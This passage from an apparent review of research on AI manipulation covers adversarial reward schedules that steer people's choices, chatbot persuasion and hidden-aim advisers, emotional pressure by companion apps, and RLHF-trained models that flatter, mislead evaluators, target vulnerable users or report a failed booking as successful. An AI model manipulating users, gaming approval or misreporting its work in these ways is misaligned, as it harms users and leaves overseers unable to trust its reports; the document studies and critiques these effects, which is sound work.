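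The adversary put more of the no-go shapes near the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes on them. It could not put them all there, because a dense cluster would have kept players alert.

### Repayments in a trust game

In the third game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, which could repay only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as it could, while the other aimed to make the two players' total earnings equal.

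The stand-in learned from 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random. They generally invested more after a generous repayment, so a selfish trustee has to repay generously early on to attract investments it can keep later. With 209 new people, the selfish adversary started with high repayments, cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary.

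That is weaker evidence of steering than it looks. A trustee that repays at random gives back half of the money on average, so one that keeps more will earn more even if investors behave as before. Better comparisons would be a trustee that follows a simple rule, such as repaying half for eight rounds and then nothing, or a human trustee told to earn as much money as possible.

The fair adversary played 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish adversary. To see why it also needed trust, suppose the investor sends $I$ units and the trustee returns a fraction $q$ of the tripled sum. The two earn the same in that round when

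$$20 - I + 3qI = 3I(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{4I - 20}{6I}$$

If the investor sends 10, returning a third leaves both players with 20. If the investor sends less than 5, $q$ is negative, so no repayment can make the round equal. The adversary therefore repaid generously at first to raise investments, and they rose over the rounds. The method used for the selfish trustee also produced this result, which many investors would probably approve of.

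A later experiment applied a similar method to advice. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) put three people in a trivia game with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant decided how to mislead the team by using a model of how the players' trust changed. It harmed the team's results with each of the two models tested. The model learned from data predicted the players' views of their teammates best, but one based on psychological principles did nearly as well, much as the hand-written rule performed comparably to the trained adversary.

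### Attractors and an audit of reward schedules

If reward timing can steer people, a regulator might want to detect that steering from records of behaviour. *Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to do this, based on a reanalysis of the two-option and inhibition games.

An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (2025) describes how neuroscientists use the idea to explain memory and decisions. In *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (2024), Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues used small neural networks to look for attractors in human choices. Researchers can find an attractor in a model of a chooser by repeatedly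 feeding the model the same event, such as "picked the first option, won nothing", until its preference stops changing. The value where it stops is called a fixed point.

George and colleagues used networks with only four hidden units, small enough to map in full. In the two-option game, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 under ordinary schedules to +1.11 under the adversary. If these are log odds, as the paper's units of measurement suggest, a 56–44 preference for one option became a 75–25 preference for the other. The researchers describe this as a change in the whole landscape of choice rather than a series of separate pushes.

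Another abstract of *Attractor Inversion* makes a narrower claim, that only responses to winning nothing shifted detectably in the two-option game. This fits the adversary's tactics, which rely on players continuing to choose the target through stretches without reward.

The players' way of choosing may not have changed. A model's fixed points depend on its settings, and Dezfouli and colleagues froze the settings of their stand-in model before training the adversary against it. The stand-in's fixed points therefore could not move, yet it still picked the target 76.4% of the time. A small network fitted to steered choices might show a different fixed point only because its data cover different situations. Researchers could check this by fitting the small networks to the frozen stand-in's choices, with and without the adversary. If the fixed point still appeared to move, the method would be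 detecting the reward schedule rather than a change in the person.

The inhibition game raises a similar doubt. Its no-go fixed point moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If these values are read as log odds of pressing or of holding back, one of them implies that people get most no-go trials wrong. But people averaged only 9.5 or 11.7 errors in the entire game, which had 35 no-go trials, so on average they got most of those trials right. The fixed point is where the model would end up after an endless run of no-go shapes, which no player saw.

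George and colleagues also report that a person's baseline fixed point predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. Some of this relationship may come from how susceptibility is calculated. If it is the later value minus the baseline, people who start high will tend to show a smaller rise even if the two values are unrelated. In that case the slope would be −1, which is not far from the reported slope.

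The proposed audit needs a log of each user's choices, in order, showing which were rewarded, and a reference group of people who received ordinary rewards. The auditor fits a small network, finds each user's fixed point for an unrewarded choice, and flags users who have drifted outside the reference range. The evidence for this method so far is a difference between groups in two laboratory games. An auditor would also need to know how often it flags people nobody has steered, since a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million such users. A user's choices may also drift because of a sale, a new job or a change of taste.

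An auditor who could see the reward schedule would have more direct evidence. They could check whether the rewards on one option cluster at moments when the platform expects the user to pick another option, as all four right-hand rewards did in the ten-trial example.

### From a laboratory game to an app

An app that controls points, likes or discounts has some of the same powers. It can decide when a reward arrives, and it records what each user does next. Users rarely see the offers they would have received had they behaved differently. The app may also not need to train on simulated users. Dezfouli and colleagues did so because training directly on volunteers would have been too slow, which is less of an obstacle for a company with millions of users.

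However, the game leaves out most of what normally decides a choice. Its two options differ only in their rewards, and each reward is worth a cent. A shopper choosing between two shops also cares about price, quality and distance, any of which could outweigh an effect of timing. The adversary also controlled both options, whereas an app cannot control how rewarding it is to phone a friend instead. App users can also stop using the app. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a basic constraint even on helpful programs, which have to adapt to a person before that person loses interest.

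Companies don't have to obey the equal-rewards rule either. A shop that wants people to buy one brand can discount it more, which needs no subtle timing and is easier to notice. Timing matters more when the budget for discounts is fixed.

Field results suggest that much of a program's effect on choices might disappear outside the game. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a large standardised effect of 1.16 for their program, but they cite an analysis of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) that put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for unpublished failures. Better tuning could make their program stronger, as they suggest. In a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, he called the research "theoretical", though with potentially staggering implications. The experiments also ended with the game, so they don't show whether any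 preference lasted.

Dezfouli and colleagues did not test whether telling people about the adversary would protect them. In the two-option game, players can avoid being steered at all by tossing a coin before each choice, and they can still expect to win 25 cents. Showing players what the other option would have paid would probably help more, because it would expose the hidden rewards. A vague warning might do little. According to *Behind RaCaS*, colleagues who tried the team's early schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. Someone told to look for a trick could easily mistake the target's reward pattern for the trick and feel clever for following it.

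Disclosure would probably matter less in the inhibition game, where the errors are involuntary. A player who knows that more no-go shapes are coming can try to stay alert, but may still press too soon. In the trust game, disclosure could change investors' choices a great deal. An investor who knows that the trustee is trying to maximise its own earnings has good reason to send nothing in the last round, and to be wary well before that. An investor who learns that the trustee is instead trying to equalise earnings has no such reason, and might well invest more.

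## Chatbots that change beliefs and decisions

Unlike the programs in the reward games, a chatbot can influence people by giving them reasons. If it changes minds as arguments do, people should keep the conclusions that the evidence supports even after they learn how the chatbot works, whereas an effect more like an illusion should depend on some feature of the message other than the quality of its reasoning. Experiments so far give some support to both explanations. People respond to factual claims, as they would to an argument, but they seem to respond about as much to false claims as to true ones.

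### Conversations about politics

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

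Conversations with the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion 11.8 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation. Talking with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A smaller study could easily miss a gain of three points, so the two results may not conflict.

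Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 people each spend about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the conversations moved preferences by a couple of points out of 100, which he called "not a huge effect" but larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved toward that candidate, by almost 4 points for one candidate and about 2.3 for the other.

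The shifts were much larger elsewhere. Smithsonian Magazine gives an average of about 10 points in Canada and Poland, and 10 to 14 points in a small experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics. Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump already, while few people have a settled view on psychedelics. Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that about a third of the effect on voters remained after a month.

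The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the effect survives a general warning.

### Training, prompting and personal data

Larger models were more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, but size was not the most important factor. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.8 points in persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so the gap probably came from post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

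One post-training method used a copy of GPT-4o trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. The image experiments used the same general method, but their guide model scored pixels instead of sentences. Choosing replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points for two open-source Llama models, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

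Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. Some models knew the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some had also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring a message can help only if different people respond to different things, an assumption that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes as disputed. But a chatbot that had talked with someone privately for years would know far more about them than these models did, and the experiments didn't test what it could do with that knowledge.

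The instructions given to the model mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts. Telling the model to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points, while telling it to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

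### More claims, fewer of them true

Prompts that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the fact-based prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

Accuracy fell at the same time. Across the experiments, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. But the fact-based prompt lowered accuracy from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

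The false claims may be a by-product of trying to say so much. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to be truthful.

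### Debaters, canvassers and a slower chatbot

A chatbot that beats a control group may still be no more persuasive than a capable person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

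| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could have been chance.

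The AI lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Because speed, length and claims all changed at once, this comparison can't show which of them mattered. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Across the 13 groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

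People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why a chatbot that makes more claims might be more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that moves a particular listener. In both cases the chatbot persuades by argument, and the main worry is whether its claims are true. Listeners may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would be closer to the Müller-Lyer illusion. This cue works reasonably well among people, because someone who can produce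 thirty relevant facts in fifteen minutes has usually studied the subject, but a language model can produce thirty facts for either side. If participants kept their new opinions after researchers told them which claims were false, the comparison with the illusion would be much stronger.

Claude Opus 4.6 was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, they raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, and the platform blocked pasting of prepared text, so they might do better in person.

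Most of the effect on opinion faded with time. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 1.9 points suggest that people hadn't merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. When the donors got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

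### Advisers with a hidden aim

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually assume that it is trying to help. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might have a low price but require a subscription that put the total cost over budget. Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

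When the adviser had a secret instruction to promote a harmful option, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones. With a neutral adviser, they did so in 12.8% of emotional cases. The paper gives two figures for financial cases with a neutral adviser, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, but the gap is large with either. Giving the adviser a list of established manipulation tactics did not cause more harmful switches.

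The neutral adviser also moved people to the best option in about 30% of cases. So the experiment mainly shows that people take advice, including bad advice from a source they have no reason to doubt. Participants had no money at stake and little to check the advice against, because the products were invented and had no brand names. More than three-quarters of those with a manipulative adviser found it helpful. In the financial cases, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. This rose to 29% when the adviser had the list of tactics, which may have made the manipulation easier to notice.

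A much larger study at Google DeepMind also found that telling a chatbot to manipulate people often added little to its influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version of Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

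In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version. The two versions were about equally good at changing opinions, and both did better than the cards. They also made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no detectable effect on donations. On investments, both versions changed opinions and led more people to stake part of a bonus, and the tactics helped only to strengthen views people already leaned towards. The tactics made more difference on supplements, where only the version told to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so a single test of a model is weak evidence of its effects elsewhere.

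In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other people and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations don't establish causation, because a chatbot might appeal to guilt only once it is already failing to persuade.

### Guilt and curiosity at the end of a chat

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested guilt more directly in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a scripted goodbye, and recorded the reply, 200 times in each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used some form of emotional pressure, from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. No replies did in the sixth,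 a wellness app called Flourish. The audit doesn't show whether anyone designed these replies or they resulted from the models' training.

In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. On average, those who received a neutral farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. Those who received a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When the chatbot pleaded that it existed solely for them and needed them, people stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9 messages. Every form of pressure kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did, and the teaser, which kept them longest, worked equally well after a five-minute chat.

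Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained only a small part of the teaser's effect, about six or seven seconds of extra time in a follow-up experiment. With all the tactics, anger led people to write more messages but not to stay longer, as when someone stops to tell the chatbot off. Of those who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, 75% said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

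The teaser kept people about 80 seconds longer, and a person needs some of that time just to ask what the "one more thing" is. The effect is very large as a ratio because people hardly ever continued after a neutral goodbye. The experiment doesn't show that anyone came back the next day. But these people had decided to go, stayed anyway, and didn't expect to enjoy it any more than the others did, so the teaser is at least a mild exploit.

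The clumsier tactics also have a downside for the company. When another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, guilt and pretended physical restraint made them more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The teaser did not, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes the teaser especially attractive to firms. A company that tested farewells for both time spent and complaints would probably choose something like it.

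### Exposing the tactics

Knowing the tactics can help a great deal, at least when the information is specific and correct. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk choices. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply and displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click to see the relevant phrase, how it might influence them, and what hidden aim it might serve.

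On a scale of 0 to 100, people without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also had much less trust in the chatbot's intentions. Their willingness to act on its advice fell less, so some may have followed advice from a chatbot they no longer trusted. People with the interface questioned the chatbot's motives or told it to stop manipulating in only 4.6% of their messages, and 40.5% of their messages showed no resistance.

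The chatbot's influence mostly went away once people had a reason to withdraw their trust, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal however well someone understands them. This fits the idea that a hidden-aim chatbot works by misusing trust. However, the experiment had no group that received only a general warning, so the added effect of the detailed explanations is unknown. It also had no honest chatbot with warnings attached, so the same drop could have come from an interface that made people ignore all advice. Smith and colleagues found that trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups by the end of the study.

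The participants without the interface eventually learned the chatbot's hidden aim, and then rated its advice lower. The researchers did not ask them to rate the original belief again, which would have shown whether learning the aim can undo a change of mind or only prevent one.

In DISARM, the interface could also read the tactic that the chatbot wrote down before each reply, an advantage no consumer product is likely to have. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed with each other only moderately, and an automatic classifier barely agreed with either of them. The experiment shows what a reliable warning could do, but there is still no way to produce one.

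### Is there a ceiling?

The case for very strong machine persuasion is based on how persuasive AI systems already are and how easily they can be improved. In the first two of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI's average effect was at least as large as the estimated effect of any of the 275 people tested against it. Selecting from a dozen draft replies made a small open-source model much more persuasive, and a company with millions of users could search far more widely. Copies of one chatbot can talk to all of those users at once. Users can't be relied on to resist this persuasion if they can't tell true claims from false ones.

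Chatbots persuade strangers by text better than people do, but their persuasive power may still have a limit. With the fact-based prompt, the newer models in the 2026 experiments moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points, which is no more than the 15.9 points that the 2025 experiments suggested older models could reach with the best settings. The comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed, but it doesn't suggest rapid growth. People can only read so much, and the prompt that worked best already filled the conversation with claims.

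Sceptics also point to the long record of small effects from political messages. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds in an experiment with 5,267 people, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. It found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the videos. This comparison is fairer than one between Lin and colleagues' results and advertisements from other studies, because it tested both in the same experiment. People who think chatbots are strongly persuasive can answer that a better prompt would have made the chatbot more effective. They can also cite the psychologist Sacha Altay, who was not involved in either of the large 2025 studies and said that their effects were closer to those of experts talking to people one on one than to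 those of ordinary campaigning.

Even so, voters have to be willing to talk to the chatbot. The political chats in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid participants. Suppose a campaign got one voter in fifty to have the same conversation unpaid, and each moved by 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points several months later. Averaged over all voters, the shift would be about 0.26 points at first and 0.04 points later. A campaign could do better by reaching undecided voters in the last week before the election, but it would have to find them and get them to talk. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week for other reasons, so the company that runs the chatbot wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

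Another argument for a ceiling is that people are vigilant about sources. They consider who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain, and the DISARM result shows how much this can matter. But people need a reason to be suspicious, and most of Sabour and colleagues' participants reported no suspicion of the advisers that were misleading them. Knowing only that a message comes from an AI doesn't seem to be enough. Lin and colleagues' participants knew this and were still persuaded, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing that a particular adviser has a hidden aim does help, but the company behind it has a strong incentive not to disclose that aim.

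Competing messages may matter more than either of these. In an election both parties can use chatbots, and voters also hear from newspapers, friends and the other candidate. Vargiu and Nai make this point about the laboratory results, where participants heard only from the chatbot. Competition protects people less if one side has a much better model, or if the companies that supply the models decide which positions the models will argue for. It also works only when someone argues the other side. Nobody campaigns against a particular fitness tracker, and a person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may not ask anyone else. Chatbots can therefore probably influence elections, which get most of the attention, less than private decisions. They could also have more influence on people who consult the same chatbot every day, since these experiments measured the effects of isolated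 conversations and did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations on the same subject add up.

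## Models trained on approval that learn to please or mislead

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a robot to grasp objects by showing people short clips of its attempts and asking which looked better. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

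This was an ordinary visual illusion, caused by the lack of depth in a flat picture. It also fits the definition of an exploit, because the raters wanted a robot that could grasp things and would not have approved of one that only seemed to. Nobody designed the illusion, and the robot, unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, was not instructed to influence anyone. It learned this behavior because the training procedure rewarded approval, and raters approved when it appeared to grasp things.

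### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) and consists of three processes that run at the same time. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to score higher, and clips of its new behaviour go back to the person for comparison.

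If $\hat{r}(A)$ and $\hat{r}(B)$ are the scores of two clips, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer clip $A$ with probability

$$\hat{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(A)}}{e^{\hat{r}(A)} + e^{\hat{r}(B)}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

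The method is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't specify. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but the mistakes about the robot's hand all went the same way, so the reward model learned them as if they were preferences. Collecting new comparisons throughout training also helps, because people can mark down strange behaviour that the reward model has wrongly scored highly, provided they notice that something is wrong.

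Developers now use the same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models, with people comparing replies instead of clips. The reward model is the guide model in this search. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would have given a high score to the hand in front of the camera.

### When higher ratings stop meaning better answers

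A small calculation shows how this can happen gradually. Suppose a chatbot drafts several replies to a question and sends the one with the highest rating. Each draft has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, all equally likely. Some drafts also contain flattering touches. One in ten has at least one, one in a hundred has at least two, one in a thousand at least three, and so on, whatever the quality of the draft. Raters like both, so a draft's rating is its quality plus the number of flattering touches. These are the averages for the winning draft:

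| Number of drafts | Rating | Quality | Flattering touches | Quality minus touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Going from one draft to ten adds 1.8 points of quality and very little flattery. With ten drafts, the highest-rated one is nearly always of top quality, so a larger search can only choose among top-quality drafts by how flattering they are. The rating still rises by about a point with each larger search, even though quality barely improves.

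If flattery is harmless, the user loses nothing. The last column shows the result if each touch of flattery does one point of harm that raters overlook, perhaps because praise has replaced a correction. The top-rated of a thousand drafts is then worse than one picked at random. This example depends on quality having a limit and flattery having none, which seems plausible for a simple factual question but less so for difficult research.

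The general condition for this appears in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U(y)$ be the share of the model's ordinary replies that score no higher than $y$. Choosing the best of $N$ replies changes the rate of endorsement by

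$$N\,\text{Cov}\big(g(y),\,U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

When $N$ is large, $U(y)^{N-1}$ is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring replies. Selecting among drafts therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing replies are over-represented among those replies, whatever their average score. Training the model on its ratings has a similar effect. Both methods can only amplify something the model already does some of the time.

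Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong answer that the user believed. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts made agreement more likely. On the other questions, which were the majority, it made agreement less likely. A user who asks a question on which agreement scores higher has no way of knowing it.

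### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Reward models are only stand-ins for people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also makes mistakes harder for people to catch. The researchers trained small language models either to answer questions about a long passage and argue for their answers, or to write short programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 computer science and engineering students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten minutes for each program, and both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

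| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the share of correct outputs. The evaluators made an effort, since the readers used their full three minutes and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The evaluators found the wrong answers given after training more consistent and better supported, although some of the support was invented.

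Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models did not see the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no reliable way to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

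They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the original finding about the evaluators could still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But it now seems to describe a special case, in which training can't make the answers more correct and so only makes them sound more convincing. Real raters sometimes face this case, for instance when they compare two long reports on a subject they don't know. The corrected experiment is more like the first step in the table of drafts, where quality could still improve.

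### A small group of users who reward harm

A model usually has little information about the paid raters who score its responses. When users give the ratings, however, the conversation contains information about the rater, and training can teach the model to use it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small model that its developer had already trained for safety and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to report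 that the booking had succeeded.

More worryingly, even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by background details in the conversation. In the main experiment, these details suggested that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained when the researchers removed that clue.

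This targeting was much more precise than in most of the earlier cases, including the political chatbots that used personal data. The two groups rewarded opposite replies, so a model that distinguished between them earned better ratings than one that treated everyone alike. The targeting was also hard to detect, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

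Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real people, partly for ethical reasons, so their experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward such replies. Simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Training on user ratings contributed to the failure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

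OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

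A few expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which the company's release process did not test for. The automated evaluations looked good, and OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it.

Those reactions were poor evidence on this point. If training has raised approval through flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. A second measurement helps only if it can fail in a different way, as the experts' impressions could.

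The flattery was not very deceptive, since it was obvious enough for OpenAI to reverse the update within days. Milder flattery might have stayed in the model longer.

### Flattery and personal quarrels

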